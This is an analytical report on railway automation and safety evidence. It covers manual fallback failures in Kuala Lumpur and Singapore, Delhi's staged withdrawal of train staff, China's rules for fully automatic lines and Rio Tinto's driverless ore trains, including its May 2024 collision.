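A railway usually needs less evidence to add a layer of protection than to add another way to keep trains running. BART's SORS and the central computer before it could only hold trains back, so their mistakes mostly caused delays, whereas Hong Kong's third computer could also send trains forward. But Singapore's protective layers failed together, and the railway kept running after losing each one. A protective layer that fails should either stop the train or alert someone who can.

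### Is a person a safe default?

The trains in Hong Kong and Singapore had drivers in their cabs, but the drivers could not prevent the collisions. In Singapore, the staff did not know that a train could lose its protection completely. If they had known, the driver could have switched the second train to manual mode while it waited. Once it started, the driver had about six seconds to realise that an apparently normal departure was wrong and apply the brakes, assuming the train accelerated and braked at one metre per second squared. LTA concluded in *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* that the collision was not due to the actions of SMRT, the operator.

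In Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur, people had to drive the trains and also keep them apart, which is the signalling's job even at GoA1. They had to do this without the information the signalling normally provides. Drivers on older railways had signals and trip stops to protect them, so manual fallback is not a return to the way people used to run trains.

Staff on an automated railway also get little practice. If the 50-train metro had one double computer failure a year and 50 people qualified to deal with it, each could expect to face one every 50 years. Isham Ishak, who led the Malaysian investigation, said that because this kind of failure seldom happens, everyone needs to understand the procedure for it. After the crash, the operator introduced weekly emergency exercises and more frequent competency training.

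These measures suggest the operator thought its staff needed more practice, but they do not prove that loss of skill caused the collision. The findings Wee presented concern missed reports, poor visibility and a premature release. An experienced driver could also lose track of direction in a dark tunnel, and a well-trained controller could wrongly assume a job was finished. At BART, staff broke operating rules during the 1974 full-load test even though they ran trains every day. Practice helps, but equipment that keeps other trains away until the stranded one is back in contact would help more, because it would have held Train 81 at KLCC whatever the controllers believed.

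People were still useful in these cases. Somebody had to go into the tunnel in Kuala Lumpur because the control centre could no longer move the train. The automatic system had already brought the trains to a safe standstill, and the risk began when people moved them again. A person is a reasonable fallback when they can see the danger or get reliable information about it, have time to act and have practised recently. The driver in Kuala Lumpur lacked good information, and there is no evidence that he had practised enough.

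### The case for keeping fallback modes

Railway operators could argue that fallback prevents more harm than it causes, because a railway that stops completely after every failure strands people in tunnels and crowds platforms. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that a problem in the existing signalling software delayed passengers on four Hong Kong lines for over six hours in October 2018. MTR's wish for better backup was understandable, although a third computer would not necessarily have helped with a software problem shared by the other two.

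Accident reports cannot settle this argument because they describe only the times fallback failed. To judge its value, one would need to know how often the railway used it, how many of those uses ended in accidents, and what would have happened if the trains had stayed where they were. If Kuala Lumpur's fallback had worked 3,999 times before the collision that hurt 213 people, it would have caused about one injury for every 19 uses. If stopping the trains would have injured more people than that, during evacuations or in crowds, fallback would still have been the safer choice. If it had worked only 100 times before the collision, the comparison would be much worse for fallback.

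Even a favourable result would not justify every use of fallback, or the way staff carried it out. Train 40 had no passengers when its second computer failed, and Train 81 was standing at a platform, where its passengers could get off. Holding Train 81 there until Train 40's driver confirmed his position would have delayed the service by perhaps a few more minutes. The railway could have kept its manual fallback and required that confirmation before releasing the next train.

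## Delhi and China: removing staff from trains in stages

Kuala Lumpur's controllers had to send a driver into the tunnel to move a stranded train. Delhi and many Chinese cities have had less need to do this, because they built metro lines for unattended running but kept staff on the trains. With the equipment already in place, they could reach GoA4 mostly by removing staff. Delhi did this in stages, finishing in 2025. China classes most of its automatic lines as GoA4, but its transport ministry now requires a driver in the cab on new ones.

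### A runaway train before opening day

Delhi's Magenta Line runs 38 kilometres between Janakpuri West and Botanical Garden. The engineering consultancy SYSTRA (2026), which worked on parts of it, calls it the first line in Delhi designed with automation in mind. The line opened at GoA2, with drivers.

On 19 December 2017, six days before the first section opened, an empty train rolled backwards down a ramp at Kalindi Kunj depot and broke through the boundary wall. Nobody was hurt, according to Rediff's *Days before launch, Delhi Metro train rams into wall* (2017). The train had just come out of maintenance and was on its way to be washed. In a statement quoted by the Deccan Herald, the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation (DMRC) said maintenance staff had apparently not tested the brakes before the train left the shed. The person who took over the train did not check them either, so nothing held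 the train when it stopped on the ramp.

Scroll.in's *Delhi Metro authority suspends four employees after unmanned train crashes* reports that the train belonged to the new "driverless" fleet but that someone was driving it manually. The AI Incident Database's *DMRC suspends four officials, found responsible for driverless metro crash* (2017) still lists the crash under the heading "Driverless Train in Delhi Crashes due to Braking Failure". Anyone who counted accidents by their headings would attribute this one to automatic driving.

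DMRC suspended four officials, including the head of the depot, and said the accident would not affect the opening. That was reasonable with regard to the signalling, which had not failed, but the accident was more worrying as evidence about maintenance. With no driver who might notice weak brakes on the way out of the depot, an unattended train has to detect them automatically.

Three years later, PMIndia's official notice, *PM to inaugurate India's first-ever driverless train operations*, said that full automation would eliminate the possibility of human error. Automation can eliminate only the driver's errors. Maintenance staff, for example, can still leave a train without brakes at any grade of automation.

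Automation can, however, make the brake test compulsory. A trial code from China's Ministry of Transport requires trains on automatic lines to test their brakes, doors and other equipment each time they power up, and train protection must stop a train from departing automatically if the start-up fails. Delhi's train left the shed under manual control, so it would have needed a similar lock on manual driving.

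### Four years from "driverless" to unattended

A new metro line in India needs approval from the Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety before it can carry passengers. In May 2018 the commissioner spent three days inspecting the remaining 25 kilometres of the Magenta Line and approved them with 37 conditions, according to The Metro Rail Guy's *CMRS Approves Operations on Delhi Metro's Magenta Line*. The trains still had drivers then, and DMRC needed further approvals to remove them. Metro Vaartha reports an official's account of the stages.

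| Date | Step | Staff aboard |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First section opens | Driver in the cab |
| 28 December 2020 | Launch of "driverless" running | Staff still aboard |
| May 2024 | Stage 1: DMRC removes the cab partition doors and begins covering the driving console | Operator in the cab |
| August 2024 | Stage 2: the operator may leave the front | Operator anywhere on the train |
| August 2024 | Stage 3A: DMRC takes operators off half the trains | Operator on every second train |
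| May 2025 | Stage 3B: DMRC takes off the remaining operators | Nobody |

The commissioner approved every stage. DMRC's chief explained in Construction World's *Delhi Metro advances towards unmanned operations on Pink, Magenta Lines* that an attendant had to stay on each train until the commissioner agreed it could run without one.

The launch in 2020 was therefore an early step towards unattended running. From 2020 to 2022, SYSTRA reviewed all the line's existing systems and proposed improvements so that the line could move from GoA2 to GoA4. A count of safe years of unattended service that started in 2020, the date India's Press Information Bureau gives for driverless technology on the line, would include more than four years with staff aboard.

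Reports from the time also differ on the stages. In July 2024, Business Today (2024) described the line as fully driverless, with attendants on only every third or fourth train, but according to the official, every train still had an operator that month.

The order of the stages makes sense. Covering the console kept passengers away from the controls once the partition was gone. It also made casual takeovers by the operator harder, so DMRC could see how well the service ran without small manual corrections. In stage 2 nobody had to watch the track, but someone could still reach a sick passenger or a jammed door. Stage 3A then removed that help from half the trains.

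Stage 3A was the most informative because trains with and without operators ran on the same line, in the same weather and with the same passengers, so DMRC could compare how long each kind took to recover from a fault. Stage 2 was probably too short to show much, since stage 3A began by the end of the same August.

Even stage 3A could provide little evidence about rare accidents. If 14 of the line's 29 trains ran without staff for 16 hours a day over nine months and had no dangerous failures, that would show only that such failures occurred less than about once in 20,000 train-hours.

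Railway Technology reported that DMRC would next launch driverless running on the Pink Line's 57 kilometres in November 2021, after delays caused by Covid-19. Construction World's *Delhi Metro's Magenta Line Fully Driverless; Pink Line Next in Months* reported that DMRC began withdrawing the line's attendants in March 2025 and expected to finish within three or four months, which would bring the two lines to 97 kilometres without drivers. By March 2026 Delhi had also opened extensions to both lines. For this phase of expansion, DMRC planned to start automatic running with attendants again, even though Magenta Line trains had already run without them. This is a sensible precaution where the track, platforms and equipment are new.

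### What China counts as GoA4

China has far more automatic railway than Delhi. By 30 June 2026, 25 Chinese cities had opened 71 fully automatic lines totalling 2,073.8 kilometres, according to China Association of Metros figures reported by Xinhua. That was 15.6% of the country's urban rail network. The association classes 1,925.2 kilometres, or 93% of the automatic total, as GoA4. Tianjin opened its first GoA4 line, the 23-kilometre Line 8, in November.

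These figures do not show how many trains run without staff. The trial code requires new automatic metro and light rail lines to have a driver on duty in the cab whenever they carry passengers. The reason given is the current state of the technology and of the industry's ability to control risks. Older lines that do not meet the code must identify and control the risks, and comply as they replace their equipment.

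The driver watches for obstacles, damaged structures and people on the track, listens for unusual noises, and checks the situation on the train before controllers reset safety equipment remotely. The driver also answers passengers' alarms, leads evacuations and drives by hand when automatic running fails. On a new line that follows the code, the system can start the train, drive it and work the doors, which is more than GoA2 requires. But a person still watches the track, as at GoA2, so the GoA4 label is a better guide to what the equipment can do than to who is responsible for safety.

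Obstacle detection is probably the main reason for keeping the driver. The code requires only a contact detector, a beam at the front of the train that triggers the emergency brake when it hits something. It encourages, but does not require, cameras, lasers or radar that can detect an obstacle earlier. For both kinds of detector, it limits false alarms but not missed obstacles, so an insensitive detector could pass.

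The ministry also encourages cities to work on controlling trains remotely and handling several faults at once. A driver would otherwise do these jobs, so progress on them would be a better reason to remove the driver than a number of years in service.

Delhi removed the cab partition doors when it began withdrawing staff from its trains. In China, new trains must have a barrier that keeps passengers away from the driver, though designers may make it removable in case the train later runs unattended.

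The code also requires operators of automatic lines to schedule manual driving to keep their drivers in practice. The ministry's separate pre-opening assessment rules require drivers to cover at least 5,000 kilometres under supervision before qualifying, including 1,000 on the line itself. Each morning, before passengers travel, an empty train must run over the line at reduced speed, preferably driven by hand. Driving it by hand gives some drivers regular practice and puts a person at the front to look for damage. British guidance does not require such a run every day.

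### Who approves a Chinese line

A new line has to pass two assessments under the ministry's 2023 rules on operational safety. The first comes before "initial operation", when the line starts to carry passengers, and the second before "formal operation", at least a year later.

The line first undergoes at least three months of trial running without passengers. For at least 20 consecutive days, the trains must follow the timetable planned for opening, and on an automatic line they must do so in fully automatic mode. The city's transport authority then hires an independent assessor to examine the line, the test results and the operator's preparations. If the line passes, the authority reports to the city government and applies for permission to begin initial operation.

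Before formal operation, the line must go a year without a derailment, a collision, a death or an interruption of two hours or more. A second assessment follows, and the authority again reports to the city government. A line should normally reach this point within three years of opening. After that, the authority has the whole network assessed every three to five years.

The assessor must not have helped to design, build, supervise or test the line, and its experts must not have worked for the organisations under assessment in the previous three years. But the city chooses the assessor and wants its line to open. The ministry tries to counter this by publishing ratings of assessors' work, and a city can bring in outside experts to check that the assessor follows the rules.

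Neither assessment specifically covers removing staff from trains. A city may order a separate assessment before new technology with a major effect on safety is introduced, and could do so if an operator wanted to withdraw its drivers. In Delhi, by contrast, the commissioner had to approve each stage of the withdrawal.

The performance figures become stricter over time.

| Measure for automatic lines | Trial running | Initial operation | Formal operation |
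|---|---|---|---|
| Timetabled trains that run | At least 99% | At least 99% | At least 99.5% |
| Trains on time | At least 98.5% | At least 98.5% | At least 99.4% |
| Distance per delay of five minutes or more | At least 100,000 train-km | At least 200,000 train-km | At least 300,000 train-km |
| Signalling faults per 10,000 train-km | At most 0.8 | At most 0.8 | At most 0.8 |
| Exits from automatic mode per 10,000 train-km | At most 1.5 | At most 1.5 | At most 1.5 |

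Most of these figures measure reliability. On a line as long as Tianjin's, with a train every five minutes in each direction for 18 hours a day, trains would cover about 10,000 kilometres a day, or 200,000 in the 20 days. Allowing no more than two delays of five minutes or longer in that distance is a demanding test of the service. But even if the line had no dangerous failures in that distance, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate of up to about one per 67,000 train-kilometres, or about one a week on this line.

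### Xi'an Line 16 and the missing tests

Chinese cities were opening automatic lines before the national rules covered them properly. The ministry's 2019 rules did not deal with the different ways automatic trains run and are staffed, so in December 2020 Shanghai's transport industry association issued its own standard for assessing the lines.

Xi'an had the same difficulty with Line 16, which it designed for GoA4 and opened on 27 June 2023. The ministry had revised its assessment rules that year, but they still described joint tests only for conventional lines. Xi'an's metro company said in November 2023 that the lack of a standard for automatic functions had complicated both the acceptance tests and the safety assessment. It proposed a provincial standard to prevent the same problem on the next three automatic lines.

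Under the national timetable, Line 16 could move to formal operation from June 2024 and should normally have done so by June 2026. Neither date determines when a driver may leave the train. The minimum year of initial operation applies to the whole railway, and a line can complete it with drivers aboard every day.

The current assessment rules fill the gap with extra tests, which China's Ministry of Transport describes. Testers start up the maximum number of trains at once, simulate failures during start-up, set off several passenger alarms together, and check that trains stop when staff close a section of track to work on it.

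The wet-rail test is particularly useful because it can reveal braking problems before a line opens, whereas BART learned about its wet-weather braking from trains in service. Testers spray a lubricant on the wheels and rails on a steep slope and on the approach to a station, then run the train at least three times at each of its wet-weather settings. With at least one setting, the train must keep track of its position, avoid emergency braking and stop without an overrun.

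Other tests prove less. For the contact detector, testers simulate the signal that its beam would send after hitting an object. This checks whether the train brakes and alerts the controllers, but not whether the beam would detect the object.

Testers also place a two-centimetre cube in the gap between the train and the platform doors and try each position at least three times. If the detector finds the cube all three times, it could still be missing up to 63% of such objects in that position, at 95% confidence. Combining results from several positions gives stronger evidence, but only if the detector works about equally well in all of them. The test is more useful for finding a badly installed sensor than for measuring how often a good one fails.

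### What a period with attendants can show

A fixed period with staff aboard gives a railway good evidence about common problems. On the imagined Chinese line, equipment faults could force trains out of automatic mode about 550 times a year without exceeding the limit of 1.5 per 10,000 kilometres. That is enough to show which faults recur, how quickly controllers can clear them, and how often someone has to go to the train. The staffed period also gives staff time to learn their new jobs and may help passengers trust the trains.

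Running trains with an attendant aboard provides weaker evidence about safety because the attendant is part of the system being tested. If an attendant stops a train before it hits someone, no accident is recorded, but the same train without an attendant might have killed that person. The two near misses at Rosslyn in Washington, for example, would not appear in a count of collisions.

The Chinese figure for exits from automatic mode does not solve this problem, because it counts only exits caused by faults in equipment such as signals, trains and platform doors. If a driver takes over because a person is on the track, the exit does not count, although it may be the strongest evidence that the train still needs a driver. The figure also counts a fault once even if it affects several trains. This suits a measure of equipment reliability but understates how many trains needed help.

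A railway deciding whether it can remove its attendants should record every action they take, including when the train stays in automatic mode. Each record should include what the attendant noticed, whether the equipment had already detected it, and what the attendant did. Engineers could then use the train's data to work out what would have happened with nobody aboard.

| What would have happened without the attendant | What it means for withdrawal |
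|---|---|
| The system would have dealt with it in the same way | The attendant's action was unnecessary |
| The train would have waited for controllers or station staff | The railway needs to show that it can respond quickly enough |
| Someone could have been hurt | The railway must fix the cause before it removes the attendant |

Even a good log has statistical limits. If attendants acted 550 times in a year and none of those actions prevented an injury, the true rate of injury-preventing actions could still be about three a year. The log is most useful for finding specific dangers, since a single entry in the last row may justify delaying the withdrawal of attendants.

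Attendants also miss some hazards, so their log cannot be complete. A railway could fit a forward-looking obstacle detector in monitor mode and compare its record with the log. Suppose attendants report 40 obstacles in a year and the detector records 45, with 36 in common. The detector found 90% of the attendants' obstacles, and the attendants found 80% of the detector's. Together they found 49. If they miss obstacles independently, the total was about 50, so both missed about one. In fog or on a sharp curve they are likely to miss the same obstacles, so the true total would be higher.

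If this comparison showed that the detector notices obstacles at least as well as drivers do, including in bad conditions, the Chinese ministry would have grounds to drop the lookout duty. Dropping the driver's other duties would require separate evidence, such as timed drills in which controllers and station staff deal with a stalled train without the driver's help.

Delhi could have collected much of this evidence between 2020 and 2024, before it began withdrawing staff from its automatic trains. If the operators recorded what they did in those years, their logs would justify the withdrawal better than the length of the wait does. The logs would also help the next city decide how long its attendants need to stay.

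## Rio Tinto's ore trains: unattended running on an open railway

The mining company Rio Tinto runs unattended trains in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Unlike the metros, its railway is open, with public roads crossing the tracks. The system, AutoHaul, moves iron ore from 16 mines to four port terminals over about 1,700 kilometres of track. The trains carry no passengers, and few people live or work near the line. Controllers supervise the line from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

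A typical train has three locomotives and 240 wagons and is 2.5 kilometres long, according to *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System* (Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues), a paper from the supplier, Hitachi. It carries about 28,000 tonnes of ore. *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022) gives the weight of a loaded train as about 37,000 tonnes and its stopping distance as 700 metres or more. A metro train travelling at 80 kilometres per hour can stop in about 250 metres.

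### From drivers aboard to empty cabs

Rio Tinto wanted to run more trains and avoid stopping them to change drivers. Shaun Robertson, who advises the company on rail, told Jackson of Railway Gazette International in 2019 that the biggest safety gain was on the roads, because train drivers no longer had to travel as much by car to change shifts in remote places. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, and the gain doesn't depend on the machine driving better than a person.

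Rio Tinto installed new train protection before it automated the driving. Under this system, ETCS Level 2, trackside computers radio each train a "movement authority" that sets how far it may go. In one of AutoHaul's four modes, a driver controls the train by hand under the new protection. In another, the train drives itself while a driver supervises. The company could therefore gather experience of the protection and the automatic driving separately.

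Rio Tinto began running trains automatically with drivers aboard in early 2017. That July, the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) approved tests without a driver. On 2 October, the company announced that a train had travelled nearly 100 kilometres, from Wombat Junction to Paraburdoo, with nobody aboard. Railway Gazette reported that company staff and the regulator's representatives monitored the journey in real time, on the ground and in Perth.

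At the time, the system was driving about half the distance that trains covered, with drivers aboard to supervise. By the end of March 2018 its share had reached about 65%, according to Engineering News' *Rio gets accreditation for AutoHaul*, and by May the trains had covered more than 3 million kilometres automatically. Even with no dangerous failures in that distance, the 3/n rule would show only that they occurred less than about once in a million kilometres. Driverless trains went on to cover about 7 million kilometres a year, so that rate would allow up to about seven dangerous failures annually. The drivers may also have prevented accidents that a driverless train would have had.

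The regulator therefore needed other evidence. According to ONRSR's *Annual Report 2017–2018* (2018), its staff examined the railway, attended trials and visited the laboratory where engineers tested the signalling software. They also reviewed Rio Tinto's risk controls and consulted the project's independent safety assessor. ONRSR granted accreditation in May 2018, after the company provided evidence that it could manage the risks.

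The annual report lists no specific conditions on the approval, though it says inspections and audits would continue as driverless running expanded. California's regulator, by contrast, published limits on how many trains BART could run and for how long. Published limits make it easier for outsiders to judge whether a railway is still operating within what its regulator accepted.

The first loaded driverless train ran more than 280 kilometres from Tom Price to Cape Lambert on 10 July 2018, and Rio Tinto completed the deployment in December. By February 2019, 51 of its 57 trains were running unattended. The other six were too near the end of their working lives to be worth converting.

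In 2019, Rio Tinto still used drivers to control trains in the ports and coastal yards, take them through the loading stations at two mines and help push them up steep slopes. A driver also prepared each train for its main journey, then left the cab and switched on automatic driving from outside. Blue lights on the roof warn staff that a locomotive is in automatic mode, and red and green lights by the steps show whether it is safe to board.

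### Watching the crossings

In 2022 the railway had 57 level crossings with active warnings, 47 of them on the automated part of the network. The crossings have flashing lights, barriers and lasers that scan for obstructions. Cameras switch on as a train approaches so controllers in Perth can see the road.

If the lasers detect an obstruction, the signalling shortens the approaching train's movement authority so that it ends before the crossing, and the train brakes. Once the crossing is clear, the signalling issues a new authority. The train does not have to recognise a truck, because it responds to the shorter authority as it would to one protecting another train.

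This works only if the obstruction appears early enough. At 70 kilometres per hour, a train covers 700 metres in 36 seconds. If a car drives around the barriers and gets stuck when the train is closer than that, the train cannot stop in time, however well the lasers detect the car. Hughes, an engineer at Rio Tinto, acknowledges that the system cannot prevent a collision when a vehicle enters the crossing as the train does.

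Hughes notes that drivers try to prevent level crossing collisions but rarely succeed, and that Australia had 244 such collisions in five years. Removing the driver therefore does little to reduce a train's ability to avoid one. But without a driver, a collision might go unnoticed, because a train this heavy could hit a car without derailing. Rio Tinto fitted every locomotive with an impact detector and a video recorder. After an impact, the train stops, and a controller reviews the images before deciding whether it can continue.

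Hughes gives three examples of the lasers working. A truck stayed on a crossing too long, and the train stopped about 55 metres short. When another vehicle drove around the barriers, the approaching train braked automatically. The lasers also detected maintenance vehicles moving onto the rails, and the system restricted a train on the adjacent line. Hughes says the railway has been fortunate not to have really needed the lasers, but that "we know it will work when needed".

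Three successes do not justify that much confidence. A system that missed a third of all obstructions would still have about a 30% chance of detecting three in a row. Misses are also easy to overlook if the vehicle gets clear before the train arrives. Hughes lists dust, vegetation, wildlife, the sun and reflections from the barriers among the difficulties. The trains carry no standing passengers, so false alarms do less harm than on a metro, and Rio Tinto can make its detectors more sensitive.

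Away from the crossings, there was less protection against obstacles. The impact detector helps only after a collision. Hughes described cameras and other sensors for spotting people and vehicles on the track as a future development. Hitachi Rail says that, after successful testing, such a system could be installed across the fleet of nearly 220 locomotives.

### Relying on there being few people

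Rio Tinto can accept this partly because a collision or derailment is unlikely to involve many people. ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2023–2024* (2024) says collision risk depends heavily on whether a passenger train is involved. Metros use platform doors or track sensors to protect crowds beside the line. Rio Tinto has no such crowds, so it can concentrate its equipment at the crossings.

Stopping is also much safer without passengers. A stranded ore train can wait for hours without anyone forcing a door or needing evacuation through a tunnel. Trackside equipment automatically stops a train if something is dragging beneath it. If a wheel bearing overheats, the train may continue at up to 40 kilometres per hour to the next defined stopping point. Drivers in "rapid response" teams around the network can go to a stopped train, make minor repairs, and either restart automatic running or drive it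 by hand.

But a safety argument based on low exposure applies only while exposure stays low. If ten times as many vehicles used a crossing, collisions would have roughly ten times as many opportunities to occur, even if the trains and lasers worked as before. Rio Tinto's driverless trains had covered more than 30 million kilometres by 2022, but that distance would be weak evidence for running passenger trains the same way, or for running ore trains through a town.

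Even where exposure is low, Australian law, like British law, requires a railway to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Hughes cites this duty as a reason for protecting the crossings, given how much Rio Tinto was already spending on automation.

The people most at risk are often the railway's own workers. Rio Tinto built its existing electronic protection for track workers into AutoHaul and added satellite positioning as a second way to locate staff and trains. But a breakdown brings people to a normally empty part of the line when the railway is already disrupted.

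### Derailments without a published cause

On 3 September 2022, 20 wagons at the rear of a driverless train derailed on the line to the Gudai-Darri mine, according to *Australian Transport Safety Bureau*, a list of reports by the trade paper Mining Monthly. Rio Tinto had another derailment in June 2023 and then reopened the line with speed restrictions. In February 2024, a driverless train derailed, affecting one of the two lines to the company's export ports, according to *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*.

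These reports do not establish whether automatic driving caused any of the derailments. A broken rail or defective wagon can derail a train however well it is driven, but automatic driving can also contribute by applying power or brakes at the wrong time, which puts large forces on the couplings of a long train.

Like Delhi's depot crash, a 2018 runaway at the mining company BHP has been wrongly reported as a driverless accident. *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed* calls the February accident the second failure of an autonomous train and counts the BHP runaway as the first. BHP's train had a driver, who had left the cab before the train started to roll. It travelled more than 90 kilometres before controllers in Perth deliberately derailed it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, found that workers sent to secure the train had started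 applying handbrakes to the wrong one, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019).

BHP had another accident in March 2024, when a driver ran into a stationary ore train at low speed in a yard at Port Hedland. The driver had been under stress and sleeping badly, according to the ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024). Automation would remove the tired driver, but staff could still confuse one train with another, a mistake that may have caused Rio Tinto's most serious known accident with a driverless train.

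### The collision of May 2024

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a driverless train ran into stationary wagons about 80 kilometres from Karratha. The collision damaged three locomotives and 22 wagons, but nobody was hurt. The most detailed account is the Mining and Energy Union's *'A catastrophic failure of safety systems'* (2024), based on workers' reports. The union is a party to the dispute, and Rio Tinto has not confirmed the union's explanation.

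According to the union, another driverless train had broken in two between its 18th and 19th wagons at 8.05 the previous evening. Drivers took the front part away, leaving 222 wagons on the line. A crew at the northern end of these wagons was preparing to couple a relief locomotive when a mayday call at about 12.10 a.m. warned of a possible collision. The second train hit the southern end at about 12.23.

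Train protection should normally keep a train off track that other wagons occupy. The union believes controllers mistakenly bypassed this protection by sending the "On-Site" override command to the driverless train coming from the south instead of to the relief locomotive. The override was meant to let a locomotive with a driver approach a disabled train, and Rio Tinto had introduced it after an earlier collision at Marandoo.

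If the union is right, several things went wrong.

| Event | Possible cause | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| The first train broke in two | AutoHaul applied too much power at the top of a slope, or a coupling was weak | Automatic driving or wagons |
| The second train received the override | A controller selected the wrong train, and the supervisor's check missed it | Procedure |
| The system accepted the override | It did not check that a driver was aboard | Signalling design |
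| The second train kept going after the mayday | Unknown | Emergency procedure or equipment |

The union blames the first event on AutoHaul and says that trains regularly break apart at this place. Automatic control is more consistent than human driving, which makes journey times more predictable but also means that a bad power setting can affect every train that passes. Once engineers find the cause, they can correct it for the whole fleet.

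The third event is the most relevant to removing drivers. The union says that with a driver aboard, the brakes would apply unless the driver responded to the override within 30 seconds. If the system had required the same response from an empty train, the train would have stopped when none came. Better still, the system could have rejected the command, since it already had to track whether a train was running unattended. The supervisor's approval was a second check, but it depended on another person noticing the same mistake.

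If the union's times are right, the mayday came about 13 minutes before the collision. That is also troubling, because a train that can stop in roughly 700 metres should need only a minute or two to do so. Either the controllers did not know which train to stop, or they could not stop it, or the times are wrong.

Rio Tinto said nobody was in the vicinity. The union first said five workers had been at the stranded train, and later said six. Distance may explain the disagreement, because the 222 stranded wagons stretched about 2.2 kilometres and the workers were at the opposite end from the impact. But if the train had broken 18 wagons from the rear instead of 18 from the front, the crew coupling up the stranded wagons would have been less than 200 metres from the collision.

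Rio Tinto suspended the override and reopened both tracks within a week, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). The company said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. The union took the suspension as a tacit admission, but a careful company might suspend any procedure under suspicion. The suspension was a good precaution if the override had caused the collision, but otherwise the danger remained when trains started running again.

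The ATSB did not investigate, and ONRSR was still working on the case in July 2024, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. ONRSR does not appear to have published its findings. Its safety report for that year counts five collisions on running lines across Australia. It lists causes including runaways, poor train handling and trains exceeding their authority, but does not identify the individual accidents.

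Whatever the cause, a driverless train reached track where a rescue crew was working. The British principles for passenger trains forbid unattended running where someone is known to be on the track. Applying a similar rule whenever a crew goes to a stranded ore train would cause some delay, because the railway would have to keep other driverless trains well away until the crew reported that everyone was clear. No override should be able to release those trains sooner.

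## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the steps below gave a task to a machine. In Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur, equipment failures gave one back to people.

| Case | Task handed over | Evidence that decided it | Fallback | Who could refuse | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area, 1974–80 | Spacing of trains, from station supervisors to computers | Failure analysis and tests alongside the existing system | Operator in the cab; slower or more widely spaced trains | State regulator | No |
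| Washington, 2024–25 | Driving between stations | Safety certification, then explanations for the overruns | Operator in the cab | Metrorail safety commission | Yes, in 2009; restored from 2024 |
| Victoria line, 1968 | Driving between stations | Hainault trial, backed by separate train protection | Operator drives slowly | Transport minister, for the first trial | No |
| Docklands, since 1987 | Unattended running (not adopted) | Attendants still do work that equipment would have to replace | Attendant drives | The operator, under the regulator's principles | Step not taken |
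| Paris Lines 14, 1 and 4, 1998–2023 | The whole train | Software proof, comparison with existing metros, empty trains in traffic | Staff drive under the old signals (Line 1) | Prefect (Lines 1 and 4) | No |
| Nuremberg, 2008 | The whole train, among driven trains | Tests of the system and platform sensors | Emergency stop, then a check by camera | State technical authority | No |
| Osaka, 1993, and Yokohama, 2019 | The whole train | For Yokohama's restart, a reproduced fault and assessed changes | Staff aboard | At Yokohama, the operator, after a ministry review | Yes; both later restored |
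| Hong Kong, 2019 | Train separation, to a standby computer | Drills and tests that missed conflicting routes | Trains stay where they are | Government and operator | Yes, before passengers used it |
| Singapore, 2017 | Train separation, where two systems met | Running in monitor mode | Driver in the cab | Transport regulator | Yes, until the whole line changed over |
| Shanghai, 2011, and Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Train separation, back to people | Operating rules for failures | People were the fallback | Controllers, by holding trains | Kuala Lumpur tightened its rules |
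| Delhi, 2020–25 | The staff's remaining duties | Staged withdrawal | Operators aboard until the last stage | Safety commissioner, at every stage | No |
| China's new lines | Driving and doors, but not the lookout | Trial running, tests and assessments | Driver in the cab | City authorities | No |
| Rio Tinto, 2018 | The whole train | Supervised running, laboratory visits, review of risk controls | Stop and wait for a driver | National regulator | No |

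Automatic driving was rarely the reason for a reversal. In Washington, Hong Kong and Singapore, the fault was in the equipment that keeps trains apart, and in Yokohama it was in the wiring. The Osaka case comes closest to a failure of automatic driving.

Finding the cause also did not always end a reversal quickly. Washington waited a long time, though WMATA attempted a partial return to automatic driving. METRO Magazine's *The case for driverless trains by the numbers* (2015) reports that automatic driving was coming back that April on the Red Line's eight-car rush-hour trains.

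### What each kind of evidence could establish

The ranking below puts first the evidence that can reveal most about rare, dangerous failures.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Case that shows its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design analysis and proof | That a whole class of failures cannot happen, if the assumptions hold | BART: trains braked less well in the wet than designers had assumed |
| Fault injection and stress tests | How the system responds to a chosen fault or load | Hong Kong: nobody chose the combination that failed |
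| Accident investigation | What caused one accident, and often how to prevent another | Washington: the lessons of 2005 did not reach the technicians |
| Monitor mode | What the new system would have done in ordinary traffic | Singapore: an error carried over when the system took control |
| Attended service | Which faults are common and how staff deal with them | Rio Tinto: drivers may have prevented accidents that an empty train would have had |
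| Accident-free service | An upper limit on the accident rate, usually a loose one | Yokohama: 25 clean years, 17 of them before the faulty trains arrived |

Analysis and fault injection come first because they let engineers study a rare event without waiting for it to happen. They also compensate for each other's weaknesses, because a deliberate fault can expose a wrong assumption in a proof.

Accident investigation can identify a cause with more certainty than any amount of accident-free operation, and it sometimes uncovers a hazard that nobody had imagined. But it usually comes after people have been hurt, so no railway can plan to rely on it. Investigating near misses provides much of the same knowledge with less harm.

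Accident-free service is the easiest evidence to advertise. Intelligent Transport's *Championing the case for automated metros* claims that unattended metros had only one serious operational accident, in Osaka, apart from incidents on platforms and tracks. It wrongly dates the crash to the late 1980s, before the line ran without staff, and counts a few dozen injuries instead of 215. The claim is also out of date because of the later crash in Yokohama.

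### Differences between the railways

On a new line, engineers can design the trains, track, signals and stations together. London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* describes the ideal as one signalling system, one design of train and simple stations without curves, none of which London has. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, told the Office of Rail and Road that many unattended railways have extra sidings and places to turn trains round, which are easier to include in a new line.

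Conversions also bring old and new systems together. Paris managed this on two lines, but Singapore and Hong Kong both had collisions. A new line avoids that problem but has no record of its own to learn from, as BART found in 1972.

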